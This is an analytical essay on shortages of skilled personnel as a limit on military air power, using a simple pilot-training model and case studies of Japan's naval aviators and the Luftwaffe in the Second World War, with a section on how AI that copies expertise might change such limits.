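# Skilled people as a limit on military power, and what AI that copies expertise would change

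## How a shortage of skill can limit an armed force

Armed forces depend on people who can use their weapons well, and some of these people take years to train, including pilots, staff officers, codebreakers and specialists who attack and defend computer networks. A government can sometimes buy or build equipment faster than it can train people to use it, so it may own aircraft that nobody is fit to fly. Historians partly attribute the decline of Japan's naval air service in the Second World War to a shortage of trained pilots. The US Air Force and today's cyber forces also report shortages of skilled people.

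AI systems have begun to do parts of this skilled work, and whoever has the software can copy it, which nobody can do with a pilot. How much that would change the strength of states depends on how often they were held back by a lack of skill rather than a lack of fuel, machines, money or organisation.

### From recruit to specialist

Force generation is the work of recruiting, training, equipping and organising units until they are ready to fight. Herrera (2020), in *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness*, a guide for the US Congress, compares it to a production line. Recruits get initial training, then advanced training alone and with their units, and the units then keep training to stay ready. Junor (2017), in *Managing Military Readiness*, instead describes hundreds of production lines that feed one another. In an example from US naval aviation, the service trains mechanics, the mechanics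 staff a repair depot, the depot turns out flyable aircraft, and a squadron needs those aircraft before it can deploy. If too few mechanics enter training, the squadron may not notice any effect until it runs short of aircraft months later.

A training pipeline is the sequence of schools and units that turns a recruit into a qualified specialist. Its lead time is the time between deciding to have more specialists and having them. For pilots and military linguists the lead time is years, and an armed force can do little to avoid it. A company short of engineers can hire them from a competitor, but an armed force, as Junor points out, has to train novices in these skills. When the airlines hire away too many pilots of one age group, that group stays short until its last members leave. The shortage moves up the ranks with the group, so a service with too few flight leaders now will have too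 few squadron commanders some years later.

Some forces prepare for this by keeping a cadre, a small core of trained people around which a larger force can form. The cadre trains the recruits and fills the posts that need the most experience, and the recruits fill the rest.

Much of what such people know is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that comes from practice and that nobody can fully write down. In 2013 an American armoured brigade went to the Army's National Training Center to practise conventional battle for the first time since 2002, having spent the years between preparing for and fighting insurgencies. Junor reports Senate testimony by General John Campbell, then the Army's vice chief of staff, that many sergeants in charge of tank platoons had never served in a tank crew, and that some company commanders had never manoeuvred their units as part of a larger force. The brigade still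 had tanks, and the Army still had written doctrine for using them, but these sergeants and commanders lacked practice.

Tacit skill is also hard to measure, so a force can have enough qualified people on paper and still be short of skill. The US Air Force long counted a pilot as experienced after a set number of flying hours. Marken, Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *Absorbing and Developing Qualified Fighter Pilots*, found that hours alone were a poor guide, because experience also depended on what kinds of mission a pilot had flown, whether the pilot had moved up from wingman to flight leader, and how much time the pilot had spent in advanced simulators.

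### The bottleneck test

A bottleneck is the input in shortest supply, so that more of it raises output while more of anything else does not. Take an air base with 12 qualified pilots, 20 working aircraft, fuel for 18 flights a day and a headquarters that can plan 25. If each pilot and each aircraft flies once a day, the smallest of the four numbers sets the total:

flights per day = min(pilots, aircraft, fuel, command) = min(12, 20, 18, 25) = 12

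Suppose an air base has 20 aircraft, 12 pilots and enough fuel for 18 flights, and each pilot can make one flight. The base can make only 12 flights because it is short of pilots. One more pilot would add a flight, but more aircraft or fuel would not. Once the base has 18 pilots, fuel becomes the limit, and another pilot would not add a flight either.

Skill was the limit on an armed force if one more expert would have added more military power than one more machine or one more tank of fuel. This can't be tested directly, because a war can't be rerun, but idle resources are good evidence. Pilots were probably the limit if aircraft sat parked for lack of crews, and probably not if trained crews were waiting for fuel.

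Real forces are less rigid than the formula. A very good pilot gets more out of each flight, and a less skilled pilot can manage an aircraft that is easy to fly, so at any given time a force may gain from more of any one of two or three inputs. An input can also be valuable without being scarce. *Winning through people* (Foster and Wagner, 2025) calls trained personnel the most enduring strategic advantage of the United States. That may well be right, but a further thousand of them would not necessarily add more than a further thousand missiles.

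One shortage can also cause another. The US Air Force has too few experienced pilots partly because it has too few aircraft for them to train on, according to the research covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fixes to Pilot 'Crisis' Tied to Fleet Size, Flying Hours, Reserves*. At Junor's depot, a lack of mechanics led to a lack of machines. The answer to the test can therefore depend on the date. The missing input may be pilots on the day of a battle, but two years earlier it may have been the aircraft needed to train them.

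### A force of 1,000 pilots

Some simple arithmetic shows how lead times work in a long war. Suppose a force starts with 1,000 pilots, loses 10% of them every month and trains 50 new ones a month. The pilots are a stock, and the losses and graduates are flows out of it and into it:

pilots next month = 0.9 × pilots this month + 50

Suppose a force starts a war with 1,000 pilots, loses 10% of its pilots each month and trains 50 new ones. In the first month it loses 100 pilots and gains 50. Monthly losses fall as the force shrinks toward 500 pilots, the level at which losses equal the 50 graduates. It has about 640 pilots after a year and about 540 after two. The level where the force settles depends on the rates of training and loss, not on its starting size, so a country can enter a war with a superb corps of pilots and two years later have only the air force its schools can sustain.

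Now suppose that the force moves 100 pilots from the front to the schools at the start. Each of them produces one new pilot every two months, but the course lasts a year, so the extra 50 graduates a month don't begin to arrive until month 13.

| Month | Front-line pilots, no change | Front-line pilots, 100 moved to teach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 6 | 770 | 710 |
| 12 | 640 | 610 |
| 13 | 630 | 650 |
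| 18 | 580 | 790 |
| 24 | 540 | 890 |
| Long run | 500 | 1,000 |

The move doubles the size at which the force settles. For the first year, however, the front is weaker than it would have been, and the force does not make up the total months of service it lost until month 18. A commander who expects the war to end within the year is right to keep the 100 pilots at the front. The choice is harder for one who expects a long war but is losing the current battle, because the loss is visible at once and the benefit is only a forecast. Recalling the instructors in month 6 would strengthen the front the next day, but from month 13 the force would lack the graduates they would have trained, and another commander might be in charge by then.

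Researchers who study industrial firms call this pattern the capability trap. *The Capability Trap: Prevalence in Human Systems* describes how pressure for immediate results leads people to work harder and neglect maintenance and learning, which erodes their abilities. Results then fall further, and the pressure grows. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) studied one company's attempts to improve two of its main processes. They traced success or failure to the interaction between the delay from investment to reward and managers' beliefs about what was causing the poor results. The parallel proves nothing about any particular war, but an air force faces the same kind of delay, and enemy action makes the pressure much worse.

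The example assumes that instructors are safe and that the schools can find aircraft and fuel for some 600 additional students at any one time. If they cannot, aircraft or fuel becomes the bottleneck instead of instructors. The example also treats all pilots as equally skilled. If everyone at the front runs the same risk, only about 70 of the 890 pilots in month 24 were there at the start, and the other 820 learned to fly during the war. New graduates become good by flying alongside experienced colleagues, and a squadron can develop only so many at once. RAND's *Hurry Up and Wait*, a simulation of US Air Force squadrons, treats this limit as a separate quantity called absorption capacity, the yearly rate at which a unit turns inexperienced pilots into experienced ones. If a force enlarges its schools, the absorption capacity of its squadrons may become the new limit.

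### Weapons and the way armies use them

Shortages of skill matter much only if winning a war depends on who operates the weapons as well as on their number and quality. The best-known argument that it does comes from the American political scientist Stephen Biddle. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), Biddle sorted existing explanations of victory into those based on numbers, on technology and on force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics by which armies use what they have. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues for force employment.

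Biddle argues that since about 1900, weapons have been so lethal that troops who move in the open in large groups do not survive. Armies that cope use a set of methods he calls the modern system. Soldiers use cover and spread out, small units move on their own initiative while others suppress the enemy with fire, and infantry, tanks and artillery work together. On a larger scale, commanders hold reserves and defend in depth. New weapons have mostly increased the distance at which exposure is fatal, so they are devastating against an army that cannot use the modern system but much less so against one that can. But the system is complicated and demands a great deal of junior leaders, and some governments do not want them to have that much independence.

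Counts of troops and tanks should therefore predict results badly, and Biddle finds that the standard measures do no better than a coin toss. Iraq handled its modern equipment poorly in 1991, while North Vietnam made good use of less. Most forecasts of American losses in the 1991 Gulf War were more than ten times too high, and the closest was more than double the true figure.

This helps with the question of skill, but only partly. Biddle writes about land war over territory, and extending his argument to pilots or codebreakers is a guess by analogy. Statistical studies of education and battlefield performance test a related but different claim. Force employment is also a property of whole armies. If an army has able sergeants but forbids them to decide anything, training more of them will not help.

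The main objection is that technology sometimes changes how wars are fought, so that old skills lose their value. Most recently, Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argued in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that cheap, precise drones have made established doctrine unreliable, and that forces which cling to it become uncompetitive. Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025. Zagorodnyuk says its drone units have a fifth of the personnel and inflict over 80% of enemy casualties.

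In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, Biddle (2023) judged that the changes there were evolutionary and that the case for transformation was weaker than many assumed. An article in War on the Rocks, whose writers say they are revising some of their earlier views, urges similar caution. It cites historians who argue that medieval cavalry dominated because the institutions that once produced disciplined infantry had collapsed, not because the horse was a superior weapon.

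Biddle's 2023 verdict predates most of the drone production that Zagorodnyuk describes, and it is now dated as a description of the war. The theory behind it has held up better, partly because Zagorodnyuk concedes that the drones are often simple and that their effect comes from using them in great numbers, linking them in networks and adapting them constantly, all of which amounts to force employment. The two writers' real disagreement is over whether the skills that matter are old or new. Neither shows whether Ukraine would have gained more from another trained operator or from another crate of drones, and the casualty figures are not enough to tell.

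### What it would mean to copy an expert

Copyable expertise is skilled performance that exists as software, so adding another expert requires computing time rather than years of training. Current AI systems store this expertise in a file of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the system performs well. Copying the file is quick and leaves the original unchanged. Each running copy, or instance, needs compute (chips and electricity) for as long as it works.

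Training *n* people costs roughly *n* × *c*, where *c* is the cost of training one person, and the thousandth takes as long to train as the first. With software, a developer pays a large sum *F* once to build a system that can do the job, then a running cost *r* for each instance, so *n* instances cost *F* + *n* × *r*. The more experts a force wants, the more attractive software becomes compared with training people, provided that the system really can do the job.

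Losses also affect skill differently when software flies the aircraft. The force of 1,000 pilots lost a tenth of its pilots, and their skill, each month. A force that loses an aircraft flown by software keeps the skill because it still has the software, and it never has to pull 100 of its best pilots from the front to teach. But the copies share the same weaknesses, so an enemy who learns to fool one can fool them all.

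Manuals are also cheap to copy, but a manual contains only what its author could put into words, and the reader still has to practise. Simulators make practice cheaper and safer, but each person must still be trained individually. Research in Air & Space Forces Magazine found that there were still too few simulators, and that they were not good enough to give pilots experience in handling bad weather or the unexpected.

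The line between copyable expertise and an ordinary machine is not sharp. A guided missile does some of what a skilled bomb-aimer used to do, and every missile off the production line does it equally well, so armed forces have been copying narrow skills for decades. Software that could handle most of a specialist's job, including unforeseen situations, would be new. It could learn some tacit knowledge, because AI systems learn from examples and trial and error as well as from written rules. How much they can learn probably depends on how much of the job is done with data, which is all of it for a codebreaker but only part of it for a tank platoon sergeant.

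Copying an expert also does not supply the other things the expert needs. At the air base with 12 pilots, software that could do a pilot's whole job would raise the number of flights from 12 to 18 a day. Fuel would then be the limit, and more copies would add no flights until someone delivered more fuel.

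## Japan's naval pilots, 1937 to 1945

When the Japanese navy attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it had some of the best pilots in the world. By 1945 it was sending men with about 90 hours of flying practice to crash into American ships. Its decline is a standard example of a force that ran out of skilled people, and its personnel records support much of that explanation. But they also show that the navy trained far more pilots than many accounts suggest, and that at some points in the war it was shorter of carriers, mechanics or fuel than of pilots.

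### Training before Pearl Harbor

Most of the navy's flyers were petty officers, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Japanese Aviator*. Some came from the ranks after a written exam and tests of fitness and flying aptitude, and qualified in about a year. Others joined as boys of 15 to 17 and had up to three years of schooling before flight training. Flight training took about seven months, two in a primary trainer and five in an intermediate one. Pilots then spent five or six months learning one role, such as flying fighters or dive bombers. Those bound for carriers practised landing on a marked strip of airfield, then made many approaches to a carrier before landing on one.

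Officers took longer to become pilots. Zenji Abe recalled in an interview on The Portal to Texas History that he spent four years at the naval academy and some time in the training squadron before he reached flying school.

The war with China, which began in 1937, raised demand for pilots, and the navy began to relax its standards. It had previously sent only pilots with at least 500 flying hours to carriers, but in 1938 it started posting newly trained pilots there. It was slower to widen recruitment. A programme for university and college graduates took five students in its first class and only 48 in 1941.

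Japan had about 3,600 naval pilots at the start of 1942, according to tables from the official Japanese war history translated in Nippon Rikukaigun's *IJN pilots and planes*. Some 1,800 of them had qualified in the previous two years, so the schools were producing at least 900 a year. The commonly quoted figure of 1,500, which appears on the website Weapons and Warfare, may cover only front-line units.

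These pilots had flown a great deal. The average first-line pilot had 500 to 800 hours of flying time, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), for which an American commission questioned hundreds of Japanese officers and officials. Sources disagree about how many of the pilots had fought. Weapons and Warfare describes most of them as veterans of China, but the Survey found that only about 10% of navy pilots had combat experience.

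The navy kept this corps small because it expected a short war. The historian Mark Peattie, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, points out that it had no substantial reserve of pilots and no training programme that could supply one. Its aircraft gave their crews little protection for the same reason. Japanese planners did write about a war of attrition, but they expected to wear the Americans down from a chain of island air bases until Washington agreed to negotiate. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, they also thought the United States could not go on the offensive for 18 months to two years. American troops landed on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, after eight months, which was less time than the Japanese navy needed to train a carrier pilot from scratch.

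### From Midway to the Philippine Sea

Most of the Japanese naval flyers at the Battle of Midway in June 1942 survived, though popular accounts often say Japan lost the core of its naval pilots there. Japan lost four carriers and all 248 of their aircraft, but most of the aircraft went down with the ships. Cox (2017), in *Battle of Midway*, puts the dead at 110 flyers, 36 aboard the carriers and 74 in the air.

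Earlier estimates were higher. The Survey reported that destroyers had rescued two-thirds of the pilots, which implies that a third died. In 1945 interrogations published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, the air officers of the carriers *Kaga* and *Hiryu* remembered losing about 40 and 60 pilots respectively. Cox's lower figure is probably more accurate, because he takes most of his numbers from later research in Japanese sources and the official tables record only 188 aircrew lost in that entire month.

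The navy lost 1,362 aircrew during the fighting over the Solomons between August and November 1942, about 12 times as many as at Midway. Over the whole year it lost 2,468, a third of the number it had in January, and in 1943 it lost 3,638, or 40%. These figures include observers, who navigated and worked the radio, as well as pilots.

The number of pilots nevertheless kept rising. The table below groups them by time since finishing flying training, using figures from Nippon Rikukaigun.

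| Time since qualifying | End of 1941 | End of 1942 | End of 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years or more | 1,023 | 996 | 1,271 |
| Two to four years | 737 | 781 | 919 |
| Under two years | 1,810 | 2,684 | 7,481 |
| All pilots | 3,570 | 4,461 | 9,671 |

At the end of 1943, 2,190 pilots had at least two years' experience, which means they had qualified before the war with the United States or in its first weeks. About three-fifths of the pre-war corps was therefore still serving. Of the 1,810 pilots who had qualified in the two years before the war, about half were no longer serving, compared with little more than a quarter of those who had qualified earlier. Skill may have kept the more experienced pilots alive, though they may also have held more posts away from the front. Carrier crews probably fared worse than average, since Cox writes that most of the Pearl Harbor veterans who survived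 Midway died over the Solomons later in 1942.

The navy lost about two-fifths of its pre-war pilots in two years and spread the rest through a force nearly three times as large. The share of its pilots with at least two years' experience fell from half at the end of 1941 to less than a quarter two years later.

The Japanese navy planned to have its newly trained air groups ready in May 1944, but American attacks came sooner than it expected, and it sent the groups south unprepared. In June they fought in the Battle of the Philippine Sea, part of an operation lasting about two weeks in which the navy lost 1,532 aircrew. By the start of October, half of the petty officers and sailors who flew with its outer combat forces still needed training. The navy lost another 1,873 aircrew that month trying to hold the Philippines.

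### Flying hours

The Japanese pilots who attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 averaged 800 flying hours, almost three times the US Navy average, according to Weapons and Warfare. In one widely repeated set of figures, trainees in both navies had 500 hours by 1943. The American figure rose to 525 in 1944, while the Japanese figure fell to 275 that year and to only 90 hours before combat in 1945.

The 1941 figures describe serving pilots and the later ones describe trainees, so they are not directly comparable. Averages can also hide large differences. Lieutenant Okuno, who left university and began flight training in December 1943, had about 75 hours when he joined a squadron, barely a quarter of the 1944 average, according to WW2DB's *Interrogation Nav 56, Lieutenant (jg) Y. Okuno* (1945). But according to every source, Japanese training got much shorter while American training did not.

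### Why the shortage got worse

The navy expanded its flying schools late. Rear Admiral Seizo Katsumata, who had commanded training units, told interrogators in the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Ferrying and Pilot Attrition, JNAF* (1945) that planners had assumed losses of 20 to 30% of flight personnel until 1943, when they raised the assumption to 50% and sped up training. Official tables support him, implying that the navy gained about 4,400 new aircrew in 1942 and 12,100 in 1943, although some accounts claim that Japan never sped up training. The increase came after the navy had fought the first and costliest months over Guadalcanal.

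The expansion also ran into a fuel shortage. Katsumata said the navy foresaw this in 1943 but enlarged the programme anyway, hoping to find fuel somewhere. Late that year it dropped the intermediate stage of training, so new pilots had to finish learning in combat aircraft with front-line units. He blamed this change for heavy losses.

Veterans could have taught some of what the shortened course left out, but the navy kept them at the front instead of rotating them home to train their replacements. It faced the same choice as the commander with 1,000 pilots in the earlier example. It had some reason to keep them there, because its opponents kept attacking before it had recovered from the previous defeat, and a veteran sent home in the autumn of 1942 would have produced no new pilots until well into 1943.

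The navy also lost crews it might have saved. A wartime intelligence paper on ibiblio reports that Japanese aircrew seldom wore parachutes on operations and had learned to kill themselves rather than be captured. At Midway, destroyers were near the sinking carriers to pick up survivors, but crews flying the long route from Rabaul to Guadalcanal had no such help for most of the way.

Two Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, later made the best-known criticism of these policies. In their history of Midway, which Peattie quotes, they wrote that the naval air service had failed to see that air war is a battle of attrition. They argued that "a strictly limited number of even the most skillful pilots" could not defeat an unlimited number of able ones. This criticism fits the policy of 1941 better than that of 1943, when the navy was training many pilots but could no longer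 train them well.

### The American system

The US Navy accepted a somewhat lower standard in return for many more pilots. According to the Hoover Institution essay, it also put training units aboard carriers and gave its crews aircraft in which they were more likely to survive. It rotated veterans out of combat, and many of them went on to teach. The large training programme made rotation much easier because it supplied replacements. To do the same, Japan would have had to weaken a front it was already struggling to hold.

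Pilots were only a small part of the force. A carrier also needed crews to move aircraft on deck and mechanics to repair them below, often for weeks and far from any base. Fisher (2019) argues in *Sustaining the Pacific Carrier Air War* that the US Navy had no sustained success against Japan until it had enough of these technicians. The Navy had neglected them between the wars and began to expand their training only about a year before Pearl Harbor. Their number then grew from under 10,000 to nearly 250,000, though the second figure appears to include all enlisted people in naval aviation.

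The new carriers did not arrive in large numbers until 1943, which gave the schools time to catch up. Fisher concedes that nobody can yet show whether the earlier shortage of technicians held operations back, because historians have written too little about naval logistics and equipment.

### Pilots, carriers, mechanics and fuel

The results of the bottleneck test differ from year to year. The navy's own count of posts and of the people available to fill them is a useful starting point.

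| | Flyers: posts | Flyers: available | Mechanics: posts | Mechanics: available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1941 | 4,591 | 5,440 | 10,673 | 8,489 |
| End of 1942 | 5,160 | 7,333 | 13,733 | 11,227 |
| End of 1943 | 10,582 | 10,025 | 27,876 | 16,311 |

In the first year of the war, the navy had more flyers than posts for them. After Midway, its greatest shortage was of ships. It had four carriers fit for action, only one of them large, while the United States was building or preparing 13 carriers and 15 smaller escort carriers. Cox concludes that the loss of carriers, not pilots, crippled Japan's ability to attack. That seems right for a fleet battle in the summer of 1942.

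Experienced pilots soon became scarce over the Solomons, where much of the fighting was between land-based aircraft. Towards the end of 1942 the navy was using some of its older carriers to ship aircraft to Truk, its base in the central Pacific, even though ships were in short supply. Captain Kanai, who allocated new aircraft to units, said in the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Interrogation Nav 40, Captain K. Kanai* (1945) that this was mainly because the navy had too few experienced pilots to fly them there. More aircraft were lost while being ferried in 1943, which he attributed to hurried training.

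A shortage of mechanics is the strongest alternative to a shortage of pilots as the limit on Japan's naval air power in 1943. By the end of that year, the navy was short of 5% of its flyers but 41% of its mechanics. It had also lost more than 700 aircraft technicians at Midway, far more than the number of flyers who died there. Mechanics take time to train too, so this was also a shortage of skill. Over the whole war, nearly two-thirds of the navy's aircraft losses were non-operational, a category that would include accidents in training and on ferry flights. The totals are approximate because the original reports had burned, and an officer who compiled loss figures for the Americans had to work without them (interrogation on WW2DB).

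Better pilots would not have made up for Japan's other disadvantages. Peattie emphasises American radar, shells fuzed to explode near an aircraft, and much more powerful engines. By the summer of 1943, better Allied fighters and tactics were defeating the Zero, Japan's main naval fighter, and its small engine left little room for improvement. Japan had too few engineers to replace it quickly, and took twice as long as the United States to develop a new aircraft.

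By October 1944 the navy had more aircrew than it could use. For its most numerous class of fighter, it had 731 aircrew it rated operational but only 473 working aircraft, with another 317 out of service. The rating was generous, since it required little more than six months' service after graduation. Even so, another pilot of that standard would have added less to the navy's strength than another mechanic or a supply of spare parts.

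Fuel was probably the tightest limit in 1945. The navy had about 10,000 pilots in July and 6,100 aircraft when the war ended in August, so it was not short of either. It was holding many of them back for the expected invasion of Japan, but it also lacked the fuel to train the pilots properly. Late in the war it investigated making aviation fuel from pine roots.

A shortage of skilled people, mechanics as well as pilots, was therefore most likely the tightest limit on Japan's naval air power from late 1942 until the summer of 1944. Another thousand veterans in those years would have reduced accidents, improved the new air groups and increased American losses during the advance. They would probably not have changed the outcome, because the United States was about to launch so many carriers.

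### Suicide attack

In October 1944 the navy began to organise suicide attacks, which needed much less skill than ordinary ones. The pilot still had to take off, stay with his leader and hit a moving ship. But he did not have to aim a bomb or torpedo, find his way back over the sea or land on a carrier, and his aircraft needed fuel only for the outward flight. The method suited a force with thousands of pilots and very little fuel to train them. Each successful attack also killed the pilot and destroyed the aircraft, so nobody became better at it with practice.

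Experienced men often led the way to the target, but some leaders were beginners. Seizo Yasunori, who led six aircraft against the carrier USS *Bunker Hill* in May 1945, was 21 and had joined the navy as a student. Reserve officers, most of whom had come from universities and colleges, made up 23 of the 1,532 aircrew who died in the June 1944 operation and 963 of the 2,866 who died in the fighting around Okinawa between late March and the end of June 1945.

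## Germany's air force and the Allied flying schools

Germany's air force, the Luftwaffe, declined much as Japan's naval air service did, and how one decision led to the next is clearer in its records. In the winter of 1942–43 it took aircraft and instructors from its flying schools to supply armies at Stalingrad and in Tunisia. It shortened its courses to replace the pilots it was losing, lost the new pilots sooner because they knew less, and then shortened the courses again. Britain and its dominions had meanwhile put men and aircraft into schools in Canada that contributed almost nothing to the war in their first year.

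The American historian Murray (1983), in *Strategy for Defeat*, reconstructed the German side from the Luftwaffe's own monthly returns of strength and losses.

### Taking aircraft from the schools

The Luftwaffe began the war with little training capacity to spare. In 1938 its schools could either replace the losses it expected or supply crews for a larger force, but not both, according to Davie's essay *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness*. Davie blames the operations staff officers who ran the service and planned for short wars. They had also given it hardly any transport units. Many of its transports, mainly Junkers 52s, were in the schools that taught pilots to handle large aircraft and to fly on instruments in cloud or at night. When Soviet forces surrounded German troops at Demyansk and Kholm in the winter of 1941–42, the Luftwaffe used aircraft from these schools to fly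 in supplies, and lost many of the planes and crews.

Those troops held out, which encouraged Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander-in-chief, to promise a much larger airlift when Soviet armies encircled the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad in November 1942. The army thought it needed 600 tons of supplies a day, but the Luftwaffe could hope to deliver at most 350, and only by taking every aircraft from its training units. Murray's chapter *Attrition on the Periphery* records that the Luftwaffe delivered more than 300 tons on only three days and around 100 tons on most others. By early February it had lost 495 aircraft, and the deaths of instrument-flying instructors were especially damaging.

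In the same weeks, the German air force sent another 320 Junkers 52s to the Mediterranean, largely to carry troops and fuel to Tunisia. Together, the two airlifts nearly shut down the instrument schools and the schools that trained pilots to fly bombers. Transport losses on the Tunisian route remained heavy until May 1943. A captured German officer told another that "all the instructor crews were shot down in the Junkers", which was probably an exaggeration.

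Using the flying schools' aircraft to try to save an army of more than 200,000 men was not obviously a mistake. But the air commanders near Stalingrad had warned from the start that the airlift could not work, and the Luftwaffe's chief of staff said almost nothing about the long-term harm when he agreed to it.

### Shorter courses

The airlifts mostly harmed the training of bomber crews and night flyers. Fighter training suffered for other reasons. Until the summer of 1942 the schools ran at a peacetime pace, with dancing classes and skiing holidays. Then fuel ran short and more pilots were needed at the front, so the Luftwaffe cut training hours. It nearly doubled its output of new fighter pilots, from 1,662 in 1942 to 3,276 in 1943, but it lost about 2,900 in 1943 and had almost no surplus to build a reserve.

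In the summer of 1942 German trainees still flew at least as many hours as British ones. By late 1943 they flew barely half as many as their opponents, according to Murray's *Conclusion*. The gap was wider in combat types, the aircraft they would fly in battle, where they got a third of the British hours and a fifth of the American. Murray's chapter on mid-1944, *Defeat*, gives German pilots 60 to 80 hours of training in combat types, against an average of 225 for Allied pilots. The Luftwaffe's own historical section noted the difference in 1944 and suggested that pilots make up for it with "greater enthusiasm and courage".

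Poorly trained pilots crashed often. In the first half of 1943, the German fighter force lost as many aircraft to accidents and other non-combat causes as to the enemy. Accident totals alone are weak evidence of poor training, since the US Army Air Forces trained its pilots for much longer and still had more than 20,000 major accidents at home that year. Reports from individual units are stronger evidence. In January 1944, one German fighter group sent up 21 aircraft for a second flight against American bombers. It scored two victories, but four of its aircraft went missing, three pilots bailed out, another died in a crash landing, and three aircraft crashed on take-off.

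New pilots also had less time to learn from experienced ones. The Luftwaffe had used the Russian front to give beginners some experience before they faced the British and Americans. By 1944 it had fewer squadrons there and needed replacements too urgently to wait. In July its air fleet in France found that few pilots other than unit commanders had been in action for more than six months. Most had served for eight to thirty days.

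In May 1944 Adolf Galland, the inspector of fighters, told Göring that the force had lost 489 pilots in April and received only 396 from the training centres. He proposed taking pilots from staff jobs, night fighters and the eastern front. The flying schools had already released more than 80 instructors to replace lost pilots. The commander in the earlier example did the opposite, sending 100 pilots from the front to teach. At that example's rate of one new pilot per instructor every two months, 80 instructors would have trained 40 pilots a month, nearly half of April's shortfall. But the Luftwaffe had some reason to want them at the front, because an Allied invasion of France was expected at any time.

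### Pilot losses and aircraft production

The earlier example assumed that a force lost 10% of its pilots each month. Murray's figures for German single-engined fighters show a similar rate at the end of 1943 and a much higher one in 1944.

| Month | Share of fighter pilots lost |
|---|---|
| January to March 1943 | 6–9% a month |
| May 1943 | over 12% |
| July 1943 | 16% |
| August 1943 | 15.6% |
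| November 1943 | nearly 10% |
| December 1943 | 10.4% |
| January 1944 | 16.9% |
| February 1944 | 17.9% |
| March 1944 | nearly 22% |
| April 1944 | over 20% |
| May 1944 | 25% |

The force started 1944 with 2,395 pilots and lost 2,262 from January to May. Murray describes this as close to 100% of the force. Many of those lost were replacements, so more of the January pilots remained by June than that figure suggests. If every pilot had run the same risk, the monthly loss rates would have left about a third of the original group. Beginners probably fared worse than veterans, but long experience did not guarantee survival. In March two wing commanders, with 102 and 161 victories, died on operations.

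Aircraft production recovered much better. American bombing had helped to cut the output of new and repaired fighters from 1,263 in July 1943 to 687 in December. Germany then put a special staff in charge of the aircraft factories, and this staff moved work to safer places and forced production up. According to Murray's chapter *Attrition over the Reich*, Germany built some 36,000 aircraft in 1944. The number of aircraft rose by 56% over 1943, but their total weight rose by only 24%, because nearly all the additional aircraft were fighters. Some of the production figures also include repaired aircraft.

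The extra fighters did not give Germany a larger fighter force. In July 1944 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that front-line units had no more fighters than before and that the Luftwaffe had wasted the recent output. By then the factories were building hundreds of aircraft for which the Luftwaffe had neither pilots nor fuel, and the production plan had not provided for either.

For most of the war, trainees flew almost entirely in obsolete aircraft because the modern ones went to the front. The extra production ended the schools' shortage of modern aircraft in the late summer of 1944, but by then they no longer had fuel.

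### The British Commonwealth Air Training Plan

In December 1939 Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agreed to train aircrew together. Most of the schools were in Canada, which had room for airfields and was out of range of German aircraft. Australia and New Zealand also trained men at home and sent some of them to Canada to finish. South Africa and Southern Rhodesia ran similar schemes. By the time the plan ended in March 1945, the schools in Canada had graduated 131,553 aircrew. About 50,000 were pilots, and most of the rest were navigators, bomb aimers, wireless operators and gunners.

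The plan did not help in the Battle of Britain. Its first schools opened in the spring of 1940, and its first students graduated that autumn. Most of the first pilots were kept in Canada as instructors. Output did not peak until 1943, more than three years after the agreement.

Britain also faced the pressures that led Germany to take resources from its flying schools. When Germany invaded France in May 1940, Britain stopped shipping the training aircraft it had promised to Canada. The plan survived partly because North American factories could supply replacements. Germany had no such source and no safe territory for training, and by 1944 American fighters were often attacking its trainees in the air.

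The Allied schools allowed Britain to continue its bombing campaign despite very heavy losses. Bomber Command, the British force that attacked Germany mainly at night, had 764 aircraft in its front-line squadrons in January 1943. It wrote off 2,751 during the year, more than three and a half times its January strength, yet it began 1944 with 1,224. Most of its aircraft needed a crew of seven. Canada supplied only some of the replacement aircrew, since Britain also trained them at home and in other countries, but without those trained there Bomber Command would have struggled to find enough.

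By early 1944 Britain had more aircrew than it could use, and in February it agreed with Canada to start closing training schools. Some graduates waited months for a posting while the British Army was short of infantry, and hundreds of qualified air force pilots retrained to fly the army's gliders. The surplus wasted time and money, but planners had to guess the losses of 1944 a year or two in advance. If they had guessed too low, they could not have trained more aircrew in time.

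### Pilots, escorts and fuel

At the end of 1943, the Luftwaffe had 1,491 fully combat-ready pilots for its single-engined fighters but only 1,095 fighters ready to fly. In March 1944, while the factories were still recovering, Galland pleaded with industrialists for "fighters, fighters, nothing but fighters".

The count overstates the supply of pilots, because a force needs some in reserve and the Luftwaffe had lowered its standard for calling a pilot ready. Even so, one more pilot with a few dozen hours in a modern fighter would probably have added less than one more serviceable aircraft. The Luftwaffe lacked pilots good enough to survive and shoot down bombers, and sending more students through short courses could not supply them.

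Better German pilots would still have faced growing numbers of American aircraft and escorts with longer range. Until late 1943, German fighters could wait until the escorts ran low on fuel and turned back, then attack the bombers. In one week that October, German fighters and anti-aircraft guns brought down 148 bombers, and the Americans stopped sending unescorted raids deep into Germany. Extra fuel tanks and a new fighter, the P-51 Mustang, then allowed escorts to fly as far as Berlin. On 20 February 1944, American fighters attacked 13 German twin-engined fighters from the direction of the sun and shot down 11. The twin-engined fighters were too slow and clumsy to survive against single-engined ones, however well their crews flew.

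The Americans lost 226 bombers that week, many more than in the week in October, but continued their raids. The Eighth Air Force, their main bomber force in Britain, had 1,155 crews available in February, up from 479 in October. In the summer of 1943 it had lost more than 30% of its crews in each of three successive months, a worse rate than the German fighter force suffered even in May 1944. It still grew, because American schools and factories supplied more crews and bombers than it lost.

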